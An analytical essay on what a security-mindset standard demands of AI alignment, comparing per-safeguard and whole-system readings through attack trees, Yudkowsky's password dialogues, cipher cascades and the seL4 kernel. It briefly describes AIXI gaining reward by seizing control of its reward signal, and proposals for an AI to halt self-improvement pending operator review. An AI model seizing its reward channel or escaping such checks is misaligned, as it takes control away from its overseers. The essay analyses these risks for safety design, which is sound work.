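# What a security-mindset standard requires of AI alignment: every safeguard or the system as a whole

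## Two readings of the standard, and how to state them exactly

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone or something could make a design fail, including through its designer's own mistaken assumptions. It comes from computer security, where engineers judge a system by how well it withstands people trying to break it. Some researchers want the same standard in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. They argue that a capable AI searches for ways to reach its goals, and a strong enough search can find the flaw in a safety measure even if nobody meant it to. It is less clear whether the standard requires every safeguard in a design to withstand attack, or only that the design as a whole prevent the harm. A proposal built from several imperfect safeguards fails the first requirement but may still meet the second.

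The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), illustrated this way of thinking with an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed the ants there. What interested Schneier was that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger gave it. He also discussed SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, and proposed painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several commenters objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another comment, by Pat Cahalan, gave an answer that seems right. An engineer asks what a flood or a lightning strike will do to a structure, while a security professional asks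 what an intelligent opponent will do to it on purpose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI. *AI safety mindset*, an article he wrote with others for the reference site Arbital, grants that the analogy is imperfect, since an AI built correctly is not an adversary, but argues that building it correctly takes much the same scrutiny. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent that maximizes a numerical reward signal. Hutter pictured programmers controlling the signal and using it to train the agent, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would involve neither malice nor malfunction, because AIXI would be doing exactly what its definition specifies. Foreseeing it requires looking at the reward channel the way Schneier looked at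 SmartWater.

### Why an attack differs from an accident

Yudkowsky quantified the difference in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, and that it receives a billion random inputs a second. Each input has a 10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁸ = 10⁻²³⁰⁸ chance of causing misbehavior, so the first failure is expected after 10²³⁰⁸ inputs, which would take 10²²⁹⁹ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Someone who tested the program on random inputs would never see the fault, and would be right to call the program reliable as long as the inputs stayed random.

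An attacker cannot search 10²⁴⁰⁸ inputs either, but doesn't need to. The computer scientist Fred B. Schneider (2007) describes a standard case, the buffer overflow, in a draft textbook chapter. A program copies an input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking its length. If the input is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites the address where the program is due to resume. An attacker who knows the layout can put an address of his own choosing there, and the program jumps to it. Inputs that do this are a tiny share of all inputs, but he can write one down as soon as he understands the code, instead of searching for 10²²⁹⁹ seconds. Security therefore depends on whether there is a bad input he can find, however rare such inputs are.

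The googol of bad inputs in the kilobyte example is an assumption. The example shows that random testing cannot rule out such inputs, but not how many real designs have them. The record of cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify each other, provides better evidence on that question. Anderson and Needham point out in *Programming Satan's Computer* that such protocols consist of perhaps two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Satan's computer gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts it with "Murphy's computer", which is subject only to random errors.

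Yudkowsky's dialogue attributes the trouble more to optimization than to the adversary, which is why the argument also applies to AI. Optimization pressure is selection, by an attacker, a training process or an AI's own search, that makes rare failures likely to turn up. A component has adversarial robustness if it holds up on inputs selected this way, and not only on typical ones. Simple repetition can be enough to create this pressure. In *Security Principles*, a chapter from the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161, students learn to assume that if an attack works one time in a million, the attacker will try it a million times. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

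### The two readings

Any claim that a design withstands attack needs a threat model, which is a statement of who or what may attack, what abilities and access they have, and which outcomes count as failure. Schneider tells designers to settle the threat model before they design any defence, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. Here, a component is any separable part of a safety design, such as a filter on an AI's output, an overseer, an operating-system kernel or the AI's own goals. A safeguard is a component meant to prevent or limit harm.

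Fix a threat model, and let T be the set of attacks it allows.

- **Component reading:** for every safeguard in the design and every attack in T, the safeguard holds under the attack.
- **System reading:** for every attack in T, the harm does not occur under the attack.

Both readings cover every attack in T, so the system reading does not relax the standard to typical inputs. The component reading adds a second "for every", which ranges over the system's parts.

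Yudkowsky's side of the debate supports both readings. Arbital's article compares security with bridge building: a bridge builder needs to find some design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponents can think of. This is the system reading, because it refers to designs and attacks but not to parts. But the same article also commends the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, for treating every crashing bug as a security flaw, however exotic, since a crash means the code has left its intended bounds. This leans towards the component reading. Schneider favors the system reading. He writes that a system can count as secure even if some of its vulnerabilities are never fixed or even found, because some have no working attack and others are beyond the abilities of the attackers in question. For the rest, designers must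 remove the vulnerability or limit the damage. He adds that ignoring vulnerabilities that seem unexploitable is risky, since people develop new attacks all the time.

### Cut sets

To tell which parts may fail under the system reading, we need to map how failures of parts lead to the harm. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, draws such a map as a tree with the attacker's goal at the root and subgoals below it. At an OR node, the attacker needs to achieve only one child. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal, or arranging a faulty installation beforehand. At an AND node, the attacker needs to achieve every child. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

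Reliability engineers had been drawing such diagrams for accidents, called fault trees, since the early 1960s. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, show that basic attack trees and basic fault trees are the same mathematical object, and that a list of minimal cut sets captures the meaning of either. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures which, if they all occur, cause the top event (here, the harm). If any one failure is left out, the rest are not enough to cause it.

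Consider a system that is safe if A holds and at least one of B and C holds. The handbook has a physical version, in which water reaches a reactor through one valve, A, and either of two pumps, B and C. Let each letter stand for the failure of that part, with + for "or" and · for "and". Then

Harm = A + B·C

and the minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}. The set {A, B} also brings about the harm, but it is not minimal, since A was enough. A is load-bearing, a term for any component or assumption whose failure alone would let the harm occur. B and C are not load-bearing. They need only not fail together.

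| What an attack brings down | Does the harm occur? | Component reading | System reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Met | Met |
| B only, or C only | No | Violated | Met |
| B and C | Yes | Violated | Violated |
| A, with or without the others | Yes | Violated | Violated |

The system reading requires that under every attack in T, at least one member of each minimal cut set holds. It need not be the same member each time. B may fall to one attack and C to another, provided that no attack in T breaks both. CS 161 has its students assume an attacker who can chain several attacks together. If B stays broken while the attacker turns to C, then "break B, then break C" is itself an attack, and it belongs in T unless the threat model excludes it. If the attacker can combine attacks without limit, either B or C must therefore hold against every attack in T, which makes the other redundant.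 Two breakable parts can protect a system only if something limits the attacker, such as money, time, or the number of tries before somebody notices.

Schneier handles such bounds with prices. An OR node costs the attacker as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. Mauw and Oostdijk make this precise in *Foundations of Attack Trees* by adding up the costs of the components within each attack, then taking the minimum over the attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking A costs $50,000 and breaking B or C costs $15,000 each. The cheapest route to the harm is {B, C}, at $30,000. An attacker with $20,000 can break B or C but not both, so cannot cause the harm. Against that attacker, the design meets the standard on the system reading but not on the component reading. The system reading also costs the defender less. Mauw and Oostdijk observe that the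 defender can block an attack with the cheapest defence against any one of its components, but must block every attack. Here the defender must harden A and whichever of B and C is cheaper to harden, whereas the component reading requires hardening all three.

Engineers who deal with accidents would put probabilities on the same diagram. Suppose that on ordinary inputs A fails once in 10,000 uses, and B and C each fail once in 100. If the failures are independent, B and C fail together once in 10,000 uses (1/100 × 1/100), and the harm occurs about once in 5,000. By this measure, the cut sets {A} and {B, C} are equally dangerous. But an attacker will choose the cheaper one, {B, C}, every time, regardless of how often its parts fail on ordinary inputs. If the defender makes that route expensive enough, the attacker switches to the next cheapest. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the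 safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person better raises the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker can hire thugs for that amount instead.

The multiplication also assumes that failures are independent, and an attacker can make that assumption false. The handbook gives the general rule that the probability of B and C failing together is the probability of B failing times the probability of C failing given that B has. If C fails whenever B does, the joint probability is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Schneider makes this point about replicas, which are identical copies of a system run in separate places. Accidental failures of replicas tend to be independent, but an attack that compromises one replica would probably compromise the others if repeated. In the invented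 example, if C is a copy of B, breaking C after B costs almost nothing, so the price of {B, C} drops to about $15,000 and the attacker with $20,000 gets in.

The formula for accidents can't be made to fit attacks just by putting worse numbers into it. Budde and colleagues explain that attack-tree analysts usually calculate the probability of the single most promising attack, whereas fault-tree analysts combine the probabilities of all the ways to fail. For one small tree, the two methods give 0.35 and 0.455 respectively. The attack figure is lower because it assumes an attacker who commits to one route, while an accident can happen by any route. The lower figure offers little reassurance because, as they also note, the probabilities of the basic attack steps are very hard to know.

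The two readings coincide when every safeguard is a cut set by itself. If the harm is A + B + C, preventing it requires all three safeguards to hold. CS 161's maxim that a system is only as secure as its weakest link describes a design of this kind. The same chapter compares layered defences to a castle with several walls, and for that design the readings differ. Reliability engineers sometimes deliberately treat any single component failure as a failure of the system, add up the probabilities, and use the sum as an upper bound. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls this the parts count approach. For a pair of redundant amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, it gives 2 in 1,000. Counting only the kinds of failure that bring the system down by themselves gives 2 in 10,000, which is ten times lower.

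The two readings also agree if B and C fall to exactly the same attacks. Preventing their joint failure then means preventing each one's failure, so the pair acts as a single safeguard that the system depends on.

All of this assumes that the tree includes every route to the harm. Schneier suggests giving a draft to other people, over several months if necessary, and concedes that an attack may still be missing. If a branch is missing, a part that looks redundant can turn out to be essential. This is probably the best argument for the component reading as a working rule, because designers who do not trust their own tree have reason to harden B and C as if each stood alone. But hardening a part against one harm can contribute to another. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, use the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps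 people inside during a fire. The minimal cut set for that second harm is {fire, door locked}.

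## The password file: what Yudkowsky's dialogues ask of a design

A designer who doesn't trust his own attack tree can harden every part in it or look for a design that works without the parts he doubts. Yudkowsky recommends the second course in the first of his two 2017 dialogues, with a password file as his main example. The dialogue is between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

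### From a hidden file to a hash

Suppose a computer checks passwords against a file of usernames and passwords. The programmer in MIRI's dialogue worries that an attacker will read this file, so he puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Every account now depends on nobody being able to read the file. Coral dislikes this because the protective code runs less often than ordinary code, so it is more likely to contain unnoticed bugs, and because there may be a way to get data off the disk that bypasses the code altogether.

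Amber proposes encrypting the file. But the computer must decrypt it to check a login, so the key has to be on the machine too, and the attacker may steal that as well. Amber answers that he then has to steal two things. Her design replaces the cut set {F} with {F, K}, where F is reading the file and K is reading the key. But she overlooks that the attacker may not need to steal either, because the machine decrypts passwords in normal use and he may be able to trick it into doing so for him.

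Coral then asks why Amber should stop at one key. She could encrypt the key, hide the second key somewhere else, and go on to seven. Amber feels that this is silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent: someone who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which gets him the other keys too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the file and seven keys are in eight hiding places. If each failed independently one time in ten, all eight would fail together once in 100 million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance of a bug that exposes the whole disk, the risk is at least 1 in 100, however many keys there are. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain such a bug.

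Coral's solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash comes from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing one at the login prompt doesn't help him because the computer hashes it again. Finally, Coral adds a salt, a random value for each user that the computer mixes into the password before hashing and stores beside the result.

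| Design | What a thief needs | Change in the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passwords in a protected file | To read the file | Relies on nobody reading the file |
| Encrypted file, key on the same machine | To read the file and the key, or trick the machine into decrypting | Adds that the key stays secret and nobody can trigger decryption |
| Seven hidden keys | One bug that exposes the disk | Adds that none of the extra code contains such a bug |
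| One-way hash | To read the file, then invert the hash or guess the password | Removes the need for a secret file or key; adds that nobody can invert the hash |
| Salted hash | The same, separately for each user | Removes the assumption that nobody attacks all users at once |

Coral describes the hash as getting rid of an assumption, but more exactly it replaces one assumption with another, since the design now depends on nobody inverting the function. The replacement is an improvement because the function is a short, public piece of mathematics that many experts have tried to break, while the file protection is a large body of code that few people have examined. Coral allows for such replacements when she says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

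All five designs assume that an attacker can't write to the password file, and Coral never mentions this assumption. An attacker who can write to the file can replace a user's hash with the hash of a password he has chosen. Hashing makes reading the file fairly harmless, but it doesn't stop him from changing it.

### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

Amber's method is to imagine attacks, including clever ones, and block each of them. Coral calls this "ordinary paranoia" and considers it the easier half of the security mindset, which many programmers can do. The harder half is defending against mistakes in your own assumptions.

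MIRI's second example comes from a security blog. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails used to send them from donotreply@donotreply.com. They didn't own that domain, and somebody registered it and began to receive the bounced messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have thought of this attack, judged it unlikely and moved on to something more urgent. Coral would notice that she was assuming the replies went nowhere and, without estimating the likelihood of an attack, change the system so that it didn't matter where they went, for instance by leaving the original text out of bounced messages.

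Yudkowsky then applies this to AI outside the fiction. He had once discussed how to keep an AI from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching, and the other person replied that such fast improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and stop at a set threshold until a programmer had checked its progress. Likewise, it should wait for an operator's approval before using a new capability, so that nobody has to press a stop button in time. This again replaces one dependency with another, because the operator's reaction time no longer matters but the measurement and the stopping mechanism now have to work. Yudkowsky concedes this, and says he would rather worry about a system that malfunctions than about one that does harm while working as intended.

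### Checking the password arithmetic

Coral suggests that designers look for hidden assumptions by writing down their safety argument and removing every word that refers to what they want. The safety argument, which Yudkowsky calls the safety-story, is the chain of claims from which they infer that the system is safe. For the password file, Coral wants two plain statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. She rejects "Nobody can guess the password" because it only predicts that the attacker will fail, and "The password has enough entropy" because "enough" depends on the designer's wishes. She derives the limit on guesses from three other limits: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

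The limits do allow about a trillion guesses in a month. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections making one guess per second would make about 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses. The one-second rule has to apply to each connection separately, because if it covered the whole system, the attacker would get only 2.6 million guesses regardless of the number of connections. Fifty bits means 2⁵⁰, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given one.

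The first statement has a problem, though, because entropy is an average. Suppose half of all users choose "password" and the other half choose at random from 2⁹⁸ possibilities. The entropy is 1 + ½ × 98 = 50 bits, yet the attacker's first guess is right half the time. The argument works only if no single password has a probability above 1 in 2⁵⁰, and the computer can't verify this by looking at a password. As a commenter on the second dialogue pointed out, a process that picks at random among all alphanumeric strings of 6 to 20 characters has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible results, and one of them is "password123". Coral's own example of a good password, "correct horse battery staple", comes from a webcomic that puts the entropy of four randomly chosen common words at 44 bits. A trillion guesses would find a 44-bit password about one time in 18. The simplest fix is for the system to generate the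 passwords itself.

The second statement holds only at the login prompt. The hash is meant to protect the passwords if someone steals the file, and a thief can test guesses on his own machines, where none of the three limits applies. At a billion guesses a second, he can test a trillion in 17 minutes and all 2⁵⁰ in 13 days. Designers therefore use deliberately slow hash functions. At 10,000 guesses a second, the full search takes about 3,600 years.

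The salt also matters here, because without it the thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every entry in the file. Against 1,000 users with 50-bit passwords, a trillion guesses would then yield about 0.9 hits on average. With the salt, he has to do the work separately for each user. But he can read the salt in the same file, so if a particular user chose "password", he still finds that out at once. Coral therefore overstates the salt's value when she says it is there in case a low-entropy password slips through.

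### What Coral demands of the parts

The finished design doesn't meet the component reading, and Coral doesn't want it to. She makes the hash the first line of defence, then protects the file as a second line in case the hash has a secret flaw. The file protection is a backstop, an extra safeguard that the plan doesn't rely on. In MIRI's dialogue, backstops are welcome as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers new ways in.

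But Coral asks for more than the system reading does. Under the system reading, different safeguards can stop different attacks. Coral wants each route to the harm to have a primary defence that stops every attack and is "supposed to just work and be unassailable", rather than a series of weaker fences. The difference disappears if the attacker can combine attacks without limit, which is roughly the attacker Coral has in mind, since she talks about resisting major governments. If the attacker has less money or time, she would reject designs that are in fact safe.

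The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), seems much closer to the component reading. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Amber asks whether someone could make an insecure operating system secure by spending a couple of days adding password checks. Coral answers that every part an attacker can reach is a liability, as is every part those parts interact with, and every part those interact with in turn, so "You have to build all of it robustly!" She expects a secure version of a novel project to take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less.

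She then limits the demand by saying that the developers must also give up much of what they wanted the system to do. She says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose system, does, because its developers couldn't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in mind. So "all of it" means the parts an attacker can reach and everything connected to them, and the remedy is to keep that set small. A commenter added that isolation can shrink it further, leaving mainly what engineers call the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold.

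The password file still seems to be a counterexample. The login service faces the Internet and reads the file through the filesystem, so the filesystem belongs to the set, yet Coral plans for the file to leak. The conflict goes away once we specify what the filesystem must prevent. It may let an attacker read the hashes but must not let him change them, so it is a backstop for secrecy but load-bearing for integrity. The two dialogues are consistent if Coral's "all" refers to the assumptions in the safety argument. Each load-bearing assumption then has to hold under attack, and a good design has few of them. Yudkowsky doesn't put it this way, but the password example makes little sense otherwise.

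### Does OpenBSD treat every crash as a security hole?

Coral backs the stricter standard with the claim, also made in Arbital's article, that OpenBSD's developers treat every crash as a security hole. The project's records don't literally support this. OpenBSD labels some patches "security fix" and others "reliability fix", and the reliability fixes include patches for several crashes that an attacker could trigger. One, from April 2026, fixed a crash that a malicious server could cause in a program that handles Internet routing data. Another patch from the same month, which prevented a similar crash and an out-of-bounds memory read, was labeled a security fix.

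A patch from March 2026 is the clearest test. According to OpenBSD (2026), invalid SACK options in TCP packets could crash the kernel. SACK, or selective acknowledgement, lets a receiver report which stretches of data are missing, so that the sender can resend only those. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026), explains that the code checked where a reported gap ended but not where it began. An extreme enough starting point caused an integer overflow, after which the kernel tried to write to an invalid address and crashed. The bug was 27 years old when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it, using about $20,000 of computing time. Although the bug let a stranger crash the whole operating system over a network, the developers filed the three-line repair under reliability.

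Coral describes what the developers do more accurately. According to OpenBSD's security page, they fix the bugs they find without waiting for proof that anyone can exploit them, and some careless errors they had fixed turned out months later to be exploitable. The line between the two kinds of bug is apparently still unsettled, since the OpenBSD developer Bluhm (2026) lists it among the topics of a conference talk.

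Not every crash is a bad sign. An OpenBSD program can use a mechanism called pledge to renounce system functions it doesn't need. If it later tries to use one of them, the kernel kills it, so that crash means the safeguard is working as intended. Coral worries about unplanned crashes, because they prove that the programmers were wrong about their own code. This doesn't imply that every component must be unbreakable. The SACK bug also shows the limits of the remedy, since OpenBSD missed a remote crash for 27 years despite its deliberately small scope and years of auditing.

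### Twenty amateur codes

Coral illustrates her contempt for weaker safeguards with an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them in sequence, thinking that surely at least one must be unbreakable. In her example, the National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who cracks it in an afternoon. Cryptographers call such a sequence a cascade and have proved theorems about its strength.

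Even and Goldreich showed in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (1984) that encrypting with two ciphers in sequence, called a cascade, is no worse than encrypting with one. Suppose you can break the cascade and want to break only the second cipher. You can turn your problem into a cascade by choosing a key for the first cipher yourself. You then break the cascade and use the key you chose to convert the answer back. The same argument works for the first cipher, so a cascade seems to be at least as hard to break as its strongest cipher.

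In *Cascade Ciphers*, Maurer and Massey (1993) found that this proof tacitly assumes the attacker knows nothing about which messages are likely. They observe that most successful attacks in history have used such knowledge. In their counterexample, the alphabet is A, B, C, D, and each cipher has a one-bit key. The first cipher always turns A into C and B into D, and its key affects only C and D. The second always turns C into A and D into B, and its key decides whether A and B become C and D or the reverse. If the sender uses only A and B, the second cipher is perfectly secure by itself, because each message is equally likely to become C or D. But if the first cipher is applied before it, A becomes C and then A again, and B becomes D and then B again, so the cascade transmits the message unencrypted.

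A cascade of ciphers is provably at least as hard to break as its *first* cipher, provided that the keys are independent. Even an attacker who was given all the other keys would still have to break the first cipher, and those keys would tell him nothing about its key. If the order of the ciphers makes no difference, any of them can be treated as the first, so the cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher. This is true of ciphers that add a stream of key bits to the message. These also need independent keys, because if two layers add the same stream, the second undoes the first.

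These theorems set a minimum strength, so they can't settle whether Coral is right. If an intern can break each of the twenty codes, the minimum is low, but the cascade might be much stronger than its members. A further result gives a better idea. Let ε be the advantage with which an efficient attacker can tell a cipher from a random scrambling of its inputs, where 0 means he can't and 1 means he always can. For *m* such ciphers in sequence, with independent keys, the advantage is at most

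(*m* − (*m* − 1)ε) · ε*ᵐ*

plus a negligible term. With twenty ciphers and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 1 in 100,000. With ε = 0.99, it is 0.97, so the guarantee is almost worthless. Amateur codes presumably belong near the second figure, which makes Coral's joke fair. But twenty mediocre ciphers can be strong together, and she is wrong if she means that weak layers never add up.

One sound layer can also be enough when the designer can't tell which layer it is. Maurer and Massey recommend combining several keystream generators built on different principles, so that the cipher fails only if every principle fails. At least one generator must be sound and their keys must be independent, but no particular generator has to be the unassailable primary defence.

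In *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (2005), Harnik, Kilian and colleagues studied the idea for cryptography in general. Their (*k*, *n*)-robust combiner takes *n* candidate schemes and produces one that is secure if at least *k* of them are. For one-way functions *f* and *g*, a simple (1, 2)-robust combiner takes independent inputs *x* and *y* and outputs *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) together, so an attacker has to invert both functions. The obvious way to apply this to a password file, storing *f* and *g* of the *same* password, doesn't work, because the extra hash gives a thief a second function to attack and he can choose the weaker one.

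For some tasks, having one sound scheme out of two may not help. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two secrets. The receiver chooses one to learn, and the sender doesn't find out which. Harnik and colleagues proved that no combiner of the most common type can build this from two candidates when only one is sound. They did find an efficient combiner for three candidates when two are sound. Part of the difficulty is that each party needs protection from the other, and a faulty scheme may leave either one exposed.

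None of these theorems covers the way the seven hidden keys fail. In the theorems, keys are "independent" if knowing one gives no information about another, and seven random keys meet that condition even if they are all on one disk. The proofs don't protect against a bug that reads the disk. Protecting against that also requires making the keys hard to steal together, perhaps by keeping them on separate machines controlled by different people.

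### Objections from readers

A commenter on the second dialogue who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether lax security is a mistake. Thieves already have most people's credit card details, the commenter wrote, yet hardly anyone loses much, because banks reimburse them. The banks lose some money to fraud every year. Losing a hundred times as much would put them out of business, but they consider that unlikely, so they buy some precautions and decline the elaborate ones that security experts would like. If the experts were right, the commenter argued, the financial system should be about to collapse.

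Another reader replied that when you see many small holes, you should be unsure how large they might grow. That is reasonable, but the dialogue itself contains a better reply. Coral asks Amber whether the drones carry only a limited amount of cash each day, whether the company could reimburse every customer if it lost everything in transit, and whether staff check paper receipts daily to catch problems in time. Coral would evidently have been much less alarmed if Amber had said yes. She also says that for software that can't destroy anything important, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the best use of limited resources. So she doesn't object to a bank that can survive its losses, provided that something an attacker can't easily change, such as a transaction limit or the power to reverse payments, keeps those losses small. If they are small only because few thieves have tried, the bank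 is relying on the kind of guess she warns against.

The objection also assumes that whoever tolerates a loss is the one who bears it. *Security Mindset* (2022), a practitioner's list of lessons from more than twenty years in computer security, cites the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. Customers bear much of the loss from a breach, so a company's tolerance of one is weak evidence that the damage is small.

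Another commenter brought up PayPal, whose founders didn't foresee fraud but which succeeded largely by becoming good at fighting it. This counts against Coral's insistence that a project without the security mindset at the top has no hope. But PayPal could lose money, learn and try again, so its history is weak evidence about systems whose first serious failure is final. The same commenter complained that Yudkowsky gives almost no evidence that the security mindset is an innate talent, and a defender of the dialogue agreed. The complaint seems right, though the case for hashing passwords doesn't depend on whether people can learn to think of it.

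Two readers proposed paying people to break the drones, one suggesting $10 million for each hole. Someone replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that look unimportant to the person in charge. Bounties put real optimization pressure on a design, and *Security Mindset* recommends them, though its guess is that very few substantial programs could offer million-dollar bounties for a year without paying one. Surviving that year would show only that a program had withstood the people who tried to break it.

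*Security Mindset* mostly agrees with Coral about method. One client failed the same test year after year because its programmers kept filtering out the specific attack strings from the last report instead of encoding the page's output so that no such string could run. The practitioner still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, since people often need many examples before they see the general fix. Coral's best advice is to design the bad assumption out, but the practitioner's experience suggests that even experts often can't. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of web vulnerability impossible, the practitioner found scalable solutions for only about 80% of them, and many of those worked by taking away a capability, such as direct access to memory.

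The practitioner is too pessimistic about proof, arguing that security needs formal proofs and that the halting problem puts them out of reach. The halting problem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent engineers from writing a particular program so that they can prove what they need to know about it. The practitioner's own advice to divide complex systems into compartments and reason about each separately makes such proofs easier to find.

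## The helicopter and the email agent: systems that hold after one part is taken over

Dividing a system into compartments helps only if an attacker who takes over one of them can't get into the rest. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, explained that secret and unclassified work were kept apart mainly because a malicious user might write a program to get at the secret files. Accidents were a lesser obstacle to sharing. Security staff believed that shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did, and whoever saw such a secret was usually harmless.

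The operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and nearly all of that code could read and write any part of memory. Such a user might therefore need only one exploitable bug to compromise the system, which makes each exploitable bug a minimal cut set by itself. Anderson also reported that people had broken into systems whose security was added later or rested on the claim that all known bugs had been fixed.

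Anderson's remedy was to put the security decisions in one place. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program, and allows only what the program's user is authorized to do. The hardware and software that carry out these checks must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with them.
- They check every access, including those by the operating system itself.
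- They are small enough for people to establish, by analysis and tests, that they are correct.

The last requirement is about evidence, since a huge monitor might be free of bugs but nobody could know that it was. Anderson also wanted designers to start from a formal model of what "secure" meant for their system, including how people would use it and what threat it faced, and expected different threats to produce different models. This approach applies the standard to the system as a whole, while placing very heavy demands on the monitor.

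*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes a system's small trusted computing base from a much larger amount of software and hardware that can misbehave without affecting security. A part is "trusted" if security depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. For example, the computer that stores a digitally signed message and the network that delivers it can both be hostile, because the recipient checks the signature. Security depends instead on the checking program, the encryption and the keys, which belong to the trusted base.

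Lampson and colleagues then admit that this isn't quite true. When a part outside the base fails, the system may deny access it should have granted, but it must never grant access it should have denied. They call such a system "fail-secure". That is a reasonable goal for a file server, where a refused request is a nuisance, but it isn't enough for an aircraft, where a program that stops responding can cause harm. The threat model therefore has to specify whether loss of service counts as failure.

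### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system and divides memory and processor time among programs. seL4 is a very small kernel because drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or communicate with another program only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the operations allowed on it. The kernel keeps these tokens in its own memory, where programs can't forge them.

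Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved the kernel correct in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do in response to every call. They then proved, with a program that checks each step of the argument, that the C code never does anything the specification rules out. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Testing and use had turned up 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof turned up another 144.

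Later proofs showed that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing data for which they hold no capability, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. But all of these results assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. They also assume that a few hundred lines of assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches, and the boot code that sets up the kernel are correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor need separate controls. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Like Coral's password hash, these proofs replace a sweeping assumption, that thousands of lines of C contain no exploitable bug, with narrower ones that people can examine separately.

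### The helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put seL4 into vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It has one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for the camera and the link with the ground.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers rebuilt such systems in stages. The mission computer's software originally ran on one Linux system. The engineers first put that system into a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel, then split it into several virtual machines, and finally moved critical functions out of Linux into small programs that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition.

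*The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an attack on the helicopter by professional penetration testers, who had the source code and started with full administrator control of the camera's partition. They could do what they liked to the camera software, including crash it, but in six weeks they didn't manage to get out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's flight.

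Six weeks without a breakout is modest evidence by itself, since a hostile government could spend years trying. The trial was useful mainly for checking what the proof assumes, such as the hardware and how the engineers had set up the partitions. The setup matters because seL4 enforces whatever permissions its users set. If the engineers had given the camera's partition a capability for the link to the flight computer, the kernel would have let the testers use that link, and the proof would still have been correct.

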